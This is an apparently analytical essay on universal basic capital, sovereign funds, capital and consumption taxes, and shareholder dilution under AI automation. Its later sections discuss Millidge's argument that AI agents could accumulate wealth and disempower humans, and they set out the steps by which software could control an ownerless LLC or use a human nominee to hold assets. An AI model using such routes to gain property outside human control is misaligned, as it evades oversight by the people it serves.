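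Beyond that, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens switches that could shut down particular machines. Robots do not strike, but the switches would give citizens something like the power that strikers have now. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that it could be very dangerous. They also note that the ordering has exceptions, since a democratically run fund with a large stake might influence a firm more than millions of small shareholders would.

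If a government gave people cash instead of shares, they could buy shares or something they needed more, such as a new roof. Trammell and Ho's first argument for giving shares is that people used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. They also think that concentrated ownership could give a few people undue political power, in which case one person's shares help protect other people too. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than a small saver and in more kinds of firm. Trammell and Patel report that privately held firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. A national fund could buy into such firms, but most small savers can't.

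Korinek and Lockwood add that public shareholdings work like insurance, because the shares are likely to pay more just as tax revenue from wages collapses if AI replaces most workers. If AI disappoints, the shares earn modest returns, but wages and the taxes on them remain.

The choice of shares also matters. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) conclude that universal basic capital, or a basic income paid from capital taxes, is most likely to bring a lasting reduction in inequality. They expect most income eventually to go to the owners of chips and robots, because software can be copied to new machines almost instantly, while each machine has to be built. Software and hardware are gross complements in their framework, so the one that grows more slowly receives a rising share of income. On this reasoning, a fund that held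 only shares in AI developers might miss much of the income from automation.

### Alaska and Norway

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the principal but not spend it. Since 1982, the fund has paid a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year. Each year, all recipients get the same amount, regardless of age or wealth.

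In 2025 the Alaska Permanent Fund held more than $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 per resident, but that year's dividend was only $1,000. The state now withdraws about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year. An equal split of the 2025 withdrawal would have given each resident about $5,000, but more than four fifths of the money went to the state budget. Residents have no legal right to a larger share. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

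Norway taxes profits from its oil and gas fields at 78 percent and puts the state's petroleum income into a fund that invests only abroad. According to Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, the fund is worth $2.2 trillion, which comes to almost $400,000 per Norwegian. It owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Norwegians receive no individual dividends from it. The government may spend about 3 percent of the fund's value each year, its expected return after inflation, and the money helps pay for schools, hospitals and pensions. Trammell and Ho therefore class Norway's fund with proposals for free public services, and Alaska's with proposals for cash payments.

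Both governments had an unusual advantage, because they owned or could heavily tax a valuable resource that companies could not take elsewhere. A government that wanted a similar stake in data centers would have to buy it, tax the owners or persuade them to donate.

### Russia's vouchers

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving nearly every citizen, children included, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles, about $25 at the time. Holders could exchange them for shares in state firms, hand them to an investment fund or sell them for cash. By mid-1994, when the program ended, Russia had used almost 150 million vouchers to help privatize around 15,000 firms.

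Many Russians sold their vouchers right away. Surveys suggest that between a quarter and a third sold theirs, often to street dealers. By early 1993 a voucher fetched less than half its face value, even though shop prices had risen many times over. Holders put roughly another third of the vouchers into investment funds, some of which disappeared with the money.

Workers had better terms, since managers and workers in about three quarters of the firms chose an option that let them buy 51 percent of the shares cheaply. Ordinary workers held about half of the average firm's shares just after privatization. By 1996 their share had fallen to about two fifths, as managers and outsiders bought shares from them.

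Selling vouchers was often reasonable. Inflation had destroyed people's savings, employers paid wages late, and most of the new companies paid no dividends. A family that needed food could not wait years to find out whether its shares were worth anything. The largest fortunes came mainly from auctions in 1995 and 1996, not from the vouchers. In those auctions, a few bankers acquired big stakes in oil and metal companies at very low prices. A ban on selling vouchers would have left more Russians with shares, but it would not have stopped the government from selling its best assets for so little.

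### Shares that nobody could sell

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 gave Alaska Natives shares in new corporations and barred them from selling those shares for twenty years. Congress extinguished Native claims to most of Alaska and in return transferred 44 million acres and $962.5 million to the corporations. There were 12 regional corporations, more than 200 village corporations and later a thirteenth regional corporation for Natives who lived outside the state. Each eligible person usually received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received 100 in a village corporation.

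As 1991 approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and, with them, the land. Congress changed the law so that the ban on selling shares would continue unless a corporation's own shareholders voted to end it. The shares remain in Native hands more than fifty years after the settlement. However, the ban did not protect the shares' value, and it kept shareholders from selling even if they foresaw losses. Several corporations lost heavily in their early years, and one regional corporation filed for bankruptcy in 1986.

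The law also gave shares only to people alive on December 18, 1971. Anyone born later had to inherit shares or receive them as a gift. An only child might inherit 200 shares from two parents, while each of five siblings would get 40. Congress later allowed the corporations to issue shares to people born after the cutoff, and several have done so, including Arctic Slope, NANA, Doyon, Sealaska and Calista.

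Issuing new shares makes the old ones worth less. If a corporation pays $1 million a year to 1,000 equal shareholders, each receives $1,000. If it then admits 1,000 of their children on the same terms, each shareholder receives $500. Some corporations limit this dilution by issuing shares that expire when the holder dies. Universal basic capital would need a similar rule, or a reserve of shares for every new generation. Otherwise only the first generation would be given shares, and later children would depend on their parents' luck and thrift.

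### Accounts for American children

The United States has begun to give children small amounts of capital at birth. Under a 2025 law, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account, called a Trump Account, for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into low-cost funds of US shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it until the year she turns 18. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the Treasury was seeking in September to enroll up to 60 million children automatically.

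At a 5 percent return, $1,000 in the account grows to about $2,400 in 18 years and then yields $120 a year. At 20 percent, it grows to about $26,600 and yields $5,300 a year. The account could matter a good deal to someone who comes of age long after automation has raised returns, but it would do little for someone who needs an income soon.

Wealthy donors have added to the program. The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) describes a $6.25 billion pledge from Michael and Susan Dell for 25 million children, or $250 each. In October 2026, Elon Musk promised to give "every kid in America" one share of SpaceX in 2027. A share was worth about $148 that week, and 73 million children would together own slightly more than 0.5% of the company. Musk called the gift the first of many but did not explain how he would deliver it.

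### What AI companies have offered

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper covered in April (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). According to The Decoder, the fund would send proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens, and the paper also recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners. In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). By July, OpenAI had reportedly offered between 1 and 5 percent of its own shares (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also suggesting that every leading AI company give 5 percent (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

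Hill and Menke estimate that 5 percent stakes in six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would be worth about $800 billion. They say Altman's fund would eventually run out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10 percent a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have none left. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's.

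They call the sum inadequate because it is small beside the US national debt. It is also too little to live on. Divided equally, $800 billion is about $2,300 per American, which would pay about $120 a year at a 5 percent return or $470 at 20 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent tax on AI companies' shares, which would raise ten times as much if it covered the same six companies. A household of three would then receive about $3,500 a year at a 5 percent return or $14,000 at 20 percent.

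A company can pay such a tax without cash by issuing new shares to the government, which dilutes existing shareholders. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI taxes, cites Bearer-Friend and Polcz as supporters of this kind of tax on generative AI firms. Unlike a tax on profits, it would reach startups that have no profits yet.

Anthropic announced its own plan in October. If its stockholders approve, it will put 5 percent of its shares into a fund, and its board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to announce. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the highest figure reported for its coming stock market listing, the initial stake would be worth $100 billion. The fund might give money to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people.

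The public would own none of this fund, because it will be a company owned by Anthropic. It is therefore closer to philanthropy than to a sovereign wealth fund in Trammell and Ho's ordering. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the AI companies have not decided how their plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

### How a fund that pays well loses its share

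Even a very large fund can become unimportant if it pays out too much. Suppose that all capital in a fully automated economy is worth 100 and returns 20 percent a year. A public fund owns 20 of it, pays its whole return to citizens and receives no new money. Its capital stays at 20 and its payout stays at 4. The other owners spend 4 percent of their wealth a year, so their 80 grows by 16 percent a year. By the saving-gap formula, the ratio of the fund's capital to theirs after 20 years is

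(20 / 80) × e^((0.04 − 0.20) × 20) ≈ 0.01

The fund then owns about 1 percent of all capital, although it has never made a loss or sold a share. Citizens still receive 4 a year and can buy as much as before if prices have not risen. But they have lost most of their influence as customers. If they have no other income, their share of all consumer spending falls from 56 percent at the start (4 out of 7.2) to about 5 percent after 20 years.

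A fund that paid out less would keep more of its share:

| Fraction of fund paid out yearly | First year's payout | Payout after 20 years | Fund's share of capital after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 1% |
| 10% | 2 | 14.8 | 7% |
| 4% | 0.8 | 19.6 | 20% |

To keep its full share, the fund has to save at the same rate as the other owners, and citizens' yearly payment then takes ten years to reach 4.

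In a slow economy, Norway's rule of spending the expected return would reduce the fund's share of capital only slightly. If capital returned 5 percent a year instead of 20 and the fund paid out the entire return, its share would fall from 20 to 17 percent in 20 years. At high returns, the fund would still keep its purchasing power under this rule, but its share of capital would fall sharply.

The fund could pay out its whole return and still keep its share if it kept receiving new capital. In the example, the other owners would have to hand over 3.2 percent of their capital every year. The fund and the private owners' capital would then both grow by 12.8 percent a year, and so would the payout. This assumes that the owners neither spend more nor move their money out of the government's reach.

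### Taxing capital

An owner can avoid a tax on capital by building her next factory abroad, without moving the one she has. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She leaves her old investments in place and puts all her returns into the other country. At a 5 percent return, after around a decade she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. By the same calculation, it takes about two years at 20 percent. Fast depreciation speeds up the shift, since equipment in the high-tax country soon wears out or becomes obsolete.

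Today a factory needs workers, which limits where it can operate. Under full automation, it could operate almost anywhere with energy and materials, perhaps even in international waters or space. Countries competing for such factories would have reason to keep their taxes low.

They could instead agree on a common rate, and countries have cooperated on taxes before. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its bank secrecy. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits. But the United States later won its own multinationals an exemption from the main parts of the agreement.

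Trammell and Patel expect international agreement on taxes to become harder. Tax havens' economies stay small today because they have few people, so larger countries can easily punish them. If growth depended only on capital, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to threaten. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but call this hope tenuous.

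A worldwide tax would still slow growth. In an economy where capital returns 20 percent a year and owners spend 4 percent of their wealth, a 25 percent tax on returns takes 5 percent of wealth each year. If citizens spend the proceeds and owners don't change their habits, growth falls from 16 to 11 percent a year. After 20 years the economy is about 9 times its original size instead of about 25. Citizens gain a great deal, since their annual income from the tax rises from 5 to 45 for every 100 of original wealth, but each later generation starts from a much smaller economy than it would have had without the tax.

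Albrecht argues that before full automation, much of the burden of a tax on capital returns would fall on workers. If savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax, a 20 percent tax on returns means that machines have to earn 5 percent before tax, so nobody builds those that would earn 4.5. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. A global agreement does not solve this, because savers can always avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

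His objection weakens once wages no longer matter and technology keeps returns high. A 25 percent tax on a 20 percent return leaves 15 percent, which is still a strong reason to save. Only a tax above 80 percent would leave less than 4 percent. But his argument suggests that a tax suited to a fully automated economy could do harm during the decades before it.

### Taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing what owners consume, because a consumption tax with a constant rate does not penalize saving. If the tax doubles every price, an owner with $100 can buy goods that used to cost $50, or invest at 20 percent and buy $60 worth a year later. Waiting earns her 20 percent, as it would without the tax. Under a 25 percent tax on returns, waiting would earn her only 15 percent.

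In an economy without wages, a consumption tax has the same effect as a single levy on everyone's existing wealth. An actual levy would frighten owners, who would expect the government to repeat it. The consumption tax avoids this problem only if its rate stays constant. Trammell and Patel point out that if owners expect the rate to fall, they can put off spending until it does.

A government could in theory make everyone's consumption almost equal by setting an extremely high consumption tax rate and dividing the revenue equally. But a high rate would encourage people to evade the tax or make things at home, so Korinek and Lockwood bring back the tax on capital income as a second-best measure when the consumption tax has reached its practical limit.

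The tax also raises little when owners consume little. In the economy where owners spend 4 out of a net output of 20, a tax that doubled all prices would leave them with goods worth 2 and make goods worth 2 available to everyone else. The other 16 would still go into new machines that the same owners hold.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a narrower consumption tax on AI services, which companies often bill by the token, a small piece of text. AI companies can move profits to low-tax countries by transferring ownership of their software, but they can't move their customers. A tax collected where people use AI would therefore also raise money for countries without AI companies or data centers. But it would cover only final consumers and miss the AI services that firms sell to one another, which could be most AI services in an automated economy.

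Trammell and Patel prefer to tax capital, even though this would slow growth more than a flat consumption tax, because a consumption tax would let ownership become ever more concentrated. They see large inheritances as an especially good target. By one estimate, about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive. They suggest using the revenue to subsidize small inheritances, perhaps with a grant to every baby, so that children whose parents own nothing would start life with some capital.

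## Dilution by newly created capital

A child who receives shares at birth gets a stake in the companies that exist that year. Even if she keeps every share for life, she can own a shrinking share of the economy's capital, because companies founded later belong to other people. Dilution is the fall in existing owners' share of all capital when other people acquire new capital. It can leave existing owners richer or poorer, depending on who gets the new capital and what the new owners pay for it.

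### Who gets the new capital

Suppose a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares, and Ann owns 10 of them. The company sells another 100 shares at $10 each and spends the $1,000 on machines. Ann's stake drops from 10 percent to 5 percent, but the company is now worth $2,000, so her shares are still worth $100. If the company had sold the new shares at $5 each, it would be worth only $1,500, and Ann's shares would be worth $75. Selling new shares at a fair price therefore reduces existing owners' influence but not their purchasing power.

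The fair price can be hard to find. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares first traded at $111.50 and were around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If $95 was the right price, the earlier owners gave the buyers about $12 billion in value.

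New capital can also appear in a new firm that never offers Ann a share. Her fraction of all capital then falls, even if her shares hold their value. If the new firm takes customers from her company, she also loses money. Humans as a group still own everything, although ownership may have become more concentrated.

The human share of all capital falls only when new capital belongs to no human. If law or circumstances allowed an AI system to hold property, it might earn money by trading, buy machines and keep the income from them. Nearly all the evidence about dilution comes from share sales and human founders, so it has little direct bearing on this possibility.

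### Millidge's argument

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in detail that humans would lose their share of capital even if they began with all of it and markets and law kept working. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, whose wealth was in the old kind of capital when most growth went to new firms.

Owners could try to avoid dilution by indexing, which means buying a small piece of everything instead of guessing which firms will succeed. Millidge doubts that anyone can index a whole economy. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 holds large, established American companies. Venture capital funds own parts of many young firms, but most small savers can't invest in them directly, and those who invest through a pension fund pay middlemen at each step. Some firms also grow without selling shares to outsiders. Millidge points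 to industrialists who borrowed enough to buy one mine or factory and used the profits to expand, and to internet founders who needed little money to build a popular website.

Even an investor who owned part of every existing company could not buy shares in ideas that nobody has had yet. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2020) models this problem. In the model, inventors keep part of the value of their inventions and cannot sell claims on future ones. Shareholders therefore miss some of the gains from innovation even when they own the innovating firms, and they lose when new inventions make old capital less valuable.

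Millidge also describes how AI systems could accumulate wealth. Suppose humans own every data center and rent computing to AI agents that keep their own profits. One agent can earn $150 from an hour of computing and another $110. If the owners charge both $100, the agents keep $50 and $10. To prevent this, the owners would have to act as a monopoly and charge each agent everything it could earn, which would require them to understand its business as well as it does. Feudal landlords could charge tenants nearly everything because they knew roughly what a field would yield, but owners of computing in a rapidly changing economy would know much less about what each agent could earn.

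Competition among the agents would limit these profits. If a thousand agents could each earn $150 from the same hour, they would bid the rent up to almost $150. An agent can keep a large profit only while it has an advantage that others can't copy, and software is easy to copy. Millidge's mechanism is therefore strongest for agents with secret methods, unusual data or a head start in a new market.

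### How fast leakage compounds

Leakage is the part of newly created value that escapes existing owners and stays with new ones. Millidge illustrates its effect with a small number. If the original owners' share of all capital shrinks by 1 percent in each round of growth, then after 100 rounds it is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37 percent. He thinks real losses are much larger, because existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value, though he offers no measurement.

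The result depends heavily on what the 1 percent is a percentage of. The calculation above assumes that newcomers gain 1 percent of everything the original owners have in each round. If newcomers instead keep 1 percent of the value that the owners' capital newly creates, the decline is far slower. Let λ be the fraction of new value that leaks and X the number of times its original size that the economy has reached. If growth is continuous and nobody spends anything, the original owners' wealth grows at 1 − λ times the economy's growth rate, and their share is

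X^(−λ)

The table shows what they would still own.

| Size of economy | 1% of new value leaks | 10% leaks | 50% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times original | 98% | 79% | 32% |
| 1,000 times | 93% | 50% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 times | 87% | 25% | 0.1% |

If 1 percent of new value leaked to others, the original owners' share would fall to 37 percent only after the economy had grown about 10^43-fold. Millidge is right that any constant leak eventually leaves the original owners with almost nothing, but a leak this small would hardly matter on any timescale that people plan for. At 50 percent, it would matter within a generation or two of fast growth. The formula also supports his claim that rapid growth replaces owners sooner, because an economy takes about 38 years to grow a thousandfold at 20 percent a year and about 234 years at 3 percent.

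His guess that existing owners capture less than half applies to an economy where the newcomers are people. A human founder can keep a large stake because investors need her and she can refuse to work for less. An AI system that belongs to somebody has no such bargaining power, and its owner would also own any company it starts. Trammell and Patel therefore expect new entrepreneurs to stop displacing old fortunes once the entrepreneurs are themselves capital. On their assumptions, the human share stays at 100 percent and only its distribution among humans changes. They disagree with Millidge mainly about whether AI systems would keep what they earn, which today's rate of leakage can't settle.

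### What comes back to humans

Millidge's arithmetic assumes that leaked value never returns. AI systems with money would trade with people and might pay taxes to human governments, so some of it probably would return. Suppose 1 percent of human-owned capital passes to AI systems each year, and 1 percent of AI-owned capital passes back. If both sides otherwise grow at the same rate, the human share is about 57 percent after 100 years, not 37 percent, and it settles at one half. In general it approaches

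return rate / (return rate + leakage rate)

With 5 percent leaking out and 4 percent coming back, humans would end up with about 44 percent.

Part of this return flow would come from the same ignorance that lets AI agents profit. A landowner who would have accepted $100 a year for a site might receive $300 from an AI system that needs it and does not know how little she would take. But the more capable side will usually be better at judging what the other would accept, so the net flow probably favors the AI systems. People could narrow the gap by having equally capable AI advisers bargain for them, provided the advisers were loyal.

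Taxes could return more. Korinek and Lockwood's tax of about 4 percent a year on AI capital would supply the 4 percent in the example, but only if people invested the proceeds. If they spent the money on food and housing, they would remain customers without regaining any capital. Millidge himself expects humans to keep political power longer than economic power, and thinks governments may well distribute a large surplus to people who no longer take part in the economy.

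### Richer with a smaller share

Even a fairly large leak can leave people with much more wealth than they started with. Suppose all capital grows by 20 percent a year, and 5 percent of what humans own then passes to AI systems. Before any spending, human wealth is multiplied each year by

1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14

In this example, 30 percent of the new value that human-owned capital creates each year ends up with AI systems. After 50 years, humans have about 700 times their original wealth, but the economy is about 9,100 times its original size, so the human share has fallen to about 8 percent. A family that began with $50,000 would have about $35 million.

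Humans also have to spend some of their wealth on necessities such as food. If they spent 4 percent of it each year while AI systems spent nothing, human wealth would grow about 91-fold instead of 700-fold, and the human share would fall below 2 percent. AI systems would then save more than humans, just as rich owners save more than poor ones, and this would reduce the human share on top of the dilution.

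Humans can grow wealthier despite this loss of share because the economy is growing fast. If it grew by only 3 percent a year and their share of capital still shrank by 5 percent a year, they would have about a third of their original wealth after 50 years. That loss would exceed all the new value their capital produced, so newcomers would also have to take over or destroy some of the value of existing capital.

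Land is an exception to the gain in purchasing power in the 20 percent case. If land prices rose in step with the economy, shares that had risen 700-fold would buy only 8 percent as much land as before.

Millidge accepts that people with substantial, well-invested capital would probably earn high returns, and that almost everyone might have far more than they do today. His conclusion is about control, and in the example without spending, other owners hold 92 percent of capital after 50 years.

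### A century of shareholder dilution

US stock market history shows that existing owners can fall behind a growing economy even when every new owner is human. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, found that total US corporate profits had kept pace with GDP since 1929, apart from the Great Depression. Profits per share had not, because companies kept issuing new shares and new companies kept joining the market. From 1871 onward, share prices rose by 2.48 percent a year after inflation while the economy grew by 3.45 percent. The gap would have been about 2 percentage points a year if investors had not become willing to pay much more for each dollar of profit.

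Bernstein and Arnott also found that dividends per share grew more slowly than GDP in all 16 countries they studied over the twentieth century, although in Sweden the difference was only 0.2 percentage points a year. The gap averaged 2.3 points in the seven countries that escaped serious war damage, including the United States, and 4.1 points in the nine that suffered heavy destruction. In those nine, dividends per share fell by an average of 1.4 percent a year after inflation. At that rate, they would halve in 50 years, while the economy grew nearly fourfold.

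A second method, which compares the total value of listed shares with their average price, gave a similar answer. If the total value rises tenfold while the average price rises fivefold, the number of shares must have doubled. By this measure, there were 5.49 shares at the end of 2001 for each one at the start of 1926, an increase of 2.3 percent a year. Someone who owned 1 percent of the market and never bought or sold would have ended up with about 0.18 percent. The method probably overstates the growth of new capital somewhat, because an old family company that joins the exchange adds shares to the market without adding any factories.

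These investors could still have kept up with the economy. US shares returned 6.7 percent a year after inflation over the century, counting dividends, while the economy grew by 3.3 percent. An investor who reinvested every dividend and paid no taxes or fees would have seen her wealth grow about 25 times as much as the economy did. Returns exceeded economic growth in 14 of the 16 countries. The gap in growth per share mainly affects people who spend their dividends, as a population without wages would have to. People who spent only part of their dividends could keep up for longer.

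Bernstein and Arnott suspected that a technological revolution could hurt existing shareholders much as war did. Rapid obsolescence, like bombing, can make factories worthless, and replacing them requires new capital, much of which belongs to new owners. They offered this as a warning to investors in internet and biotechnology companies and did not test it. If AI made equipment obsolete every few years, a passive shareholder could be in a similar position to shareholders in a country rebuilding after a war, though AI-driven growth might be high enough to make her richer despite the dilution.

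### Buybacks and the listed market

US listed companies have since reversed the trend by buying back their own shares, which raises the remaining owners' fraction. Bernstein and Arnott found that new issues had nearly always exceeded buybacks, except in the late 1980s. Research Affiliates' *Are Buybacks an Oasis or a Mirage* reports that by 2014, buybacks amounted to 2.9 percent of the S&P 500's value, before subtracting new issues. Advisor Perspectives' *The Impact of U.S. Stock Buybacks* (2025) cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion in buybacks for 2025, far more than companies raised by selling shares.

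MSCI's *Every Share Counts* finds that buybacks have outweighed new issues in the United States, Ireland and the Netherlands, while dilution has persisted in many developing markets, including China, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The 2 percent gap therefore varies with how much new capital companies need and where they get it, and AI companies need a great deal.

Buybacks also help owners less than one might conclude from the figures. A company that buys shares at a fair price gives up cash worth as much as the shares, so each remaining shareholder owns a larger fraction of a smaller company. An investor's stake in every listed firm can rise while most new capital accumulates in firms she can't invest in.

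### Growth in private companies

Private firms' share of US corporate capital has more than doubled since 2000, which suggests this is already happening to some extent. Trammell and Patel calculated the increase from Federal Reserve data on closely held companies, which include old family businesses as well as startups. So the increase does not measure how much of the growth in new technology the public has missed.

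They attribute the trend mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A small investor can look up how many trucks a company owns, but she can't easily tell whether its unpublished research is good. If the company explained the research publicly, competitors could copy it. Large private investors can examine the firm in confidence, so they will pay more for its shares. Trammell and Patel expect AI to make such assets more important, although AI might also make them easier for ordinary investors to assess.

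Private investors have the greatest advantage while a company is growing fastest. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand rapidly, largely by taking customers from older ones. Founders, early employees and private investors own most of these firms while they are expanding. The public can share in the growth indirectly if a listed company has invested in the startup or a bank lends it money from people's savings accounts, though depositors receive interest and no share of the profits.

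Extreme inequality could further limit the public's access to investments. Companies accept the cost and scrutiny of a stock market listing because they want money from many investors. Trammell and Patel point out that if a few people owned nearly all wealth, a company could raise what it needed from them and would gain little by letting everyone else invest.

### Public access to AI companies

Anthropic's listing shows how much value can build up before most people can buy a share. The company was founded in 2021, and its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The public offering amounted to about 7 percent of those shares. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that small investors could receive up to a fifth of the offering, or about 1.5 percent of the company.

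Other savers already owned a little of Anthropic without choosing to, because ordinary US index funds hold shares in Amazon and Google. The Tech Portal reports that each company held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and that together they owned more than a sixth of Anthropic. This indirect ownership covers only startups that listed companies invest in, but it makes Millidge's description of indexing somewhat too bleak.

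Index funds can now buy a large company's shares soon after it lists. Nasdaq announced in early December that Anthropic would join its Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, about a month after its first day of trading. Products holding over $800 billion track the index, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026) reports an estimate that they would buy more than $12 billion of the shares. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) notes that SpaceX joined under the same rules earlier in the year. Fast entry shortens the wait after a listing, but index investors still miss the years before it, when the stock gained most of its value. They may also pay a higher price because other buyers, knowing the funds will buy, have already pushed it up.

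OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and expected to complete it that year, but has postponed it to the first half of 2027, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said it should be ready to list in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had already raised $122 billion from private investors, more than the $107 billion Anthropic raised from its public offering and an accompanying private sale combined. A company can therefore become one of the most valuable in the world and raise record sums without offering its shares to the public.

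Private funding has limits, however. World Journal reports that OpenAI was struggling to raise another $20 billion even after lowering its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The founders of the internet startups that Millidge describes could keep most of the shares because they needed little money. But as long as building AI requires hundreds of billions of dollars, its developers will have to sell large stakes to people and institutions that already own capital.

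That need may not extend to the businesses that AI systems later make possible. An AI agent could rent computing by the hour and start a software company with a few thousand dollars. If the company's profits paid for its expansion, it would have no reason to sell shares. Data center owners would collect rent but have no claim on the rest of the company's revenue.

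## AI systems as owners of property

When an AI agent builds a profitable software company, the profits legally belong to the people or companies that own or use the agent. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), US law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, meaning entities that can hold rights and duties. An AI system therefore can't own a share, hold a bank account in its own name or sue a customer who doesn't pay.

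Recent rulings and statutes have mostly confirmed this position. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because a copyright belongs first to its author and a machine cannot own property. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that exclude AI systems from legal personhood. Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, after a debate mostly about animals and the environment.

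These laws have little immediate effect, but they stop judges from recognizing AI systems as persons. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, argues that judges might otherwise do so by analogy with corporate rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law as violating the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

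A legislature could also choose to make AI systems legal persons. Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths* that some legal systems already treat temples and a river as persons. He thinks most countries could do the same for AI systems, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. If one country did it, others would probably recognize the new persons too.

### Companies without human members

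An AI system would not need to be a legal person if it could control one. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued for more than a decade that US law already lets software control a company that no human owns. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules in an operating agreement:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
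2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She leaves the company, and nobody replaces her.

The company still owns its bank account and must follow the agreement. It is now an AI-owned firm, meaning one whose profits belong to an AI system or to no human.

The third step is the weak point because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern replies that some of these laws let an operating agreement override the rule, and that two LLCs could each be the other's only member. A court might reject both arrangements, since legislatures did not write these laws to create ownerless companies. Courts do not appear to have settled the question, so anyone who set up such a company would risk losing its assets.

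Corporate law is more restrictive. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires corporate directors to be human. But Wyoming and Tennessee have statutes that let software govern decentralized autonomous organizations in place of managers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) presents these statutes as a precedent for companies run by AI. The organizations normally have human members who vote, so the statutes don't settle whether a company can operate without human members.

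Tennessee now has both this statute and a ban on AI personhood. The two are compatible because the state bans don't address whether a system that is not a person may run a company. An Ohio bill would go further and bar AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime.

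### Owners in name only

Formal ownership is ownership a court would recognize. Effective ownership means deciding how to use an asset and being able to stop others from taking it. The two can belong to different parties. Roman slave law provides a clear example of control without title. A slave could not own property, but his master could let him run a business with a separate fund, the *peculium*. The slave decided what to buy and sell, though the fund remained the master's. Chesterman, however, thinks that long-discarded slave law is a poor basis for giving AI systems legal status.

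An AI system could get a similar result through a nominee, a person who holds assets in her own name but follows someone else's instructions. A nominee holding $1 million for an AI system could keep the money, and the system could not sue her. If she could earn 5 percent on it, she would want at least $50,000 a year not to take it. An AI system that earned 20 percent could pay her that and still add $150,000 a year to its fund. One that earned only 5 percent would have nothing left after paying her, unless it could stop her from taking the money some other way, such as by being the only one with the passwords.

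Official records would often not reveal the arrangement. Delaware and Wyoming, for example, don't require an LLC to name its owners when it registers, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a federal requirement to report who really owns them.

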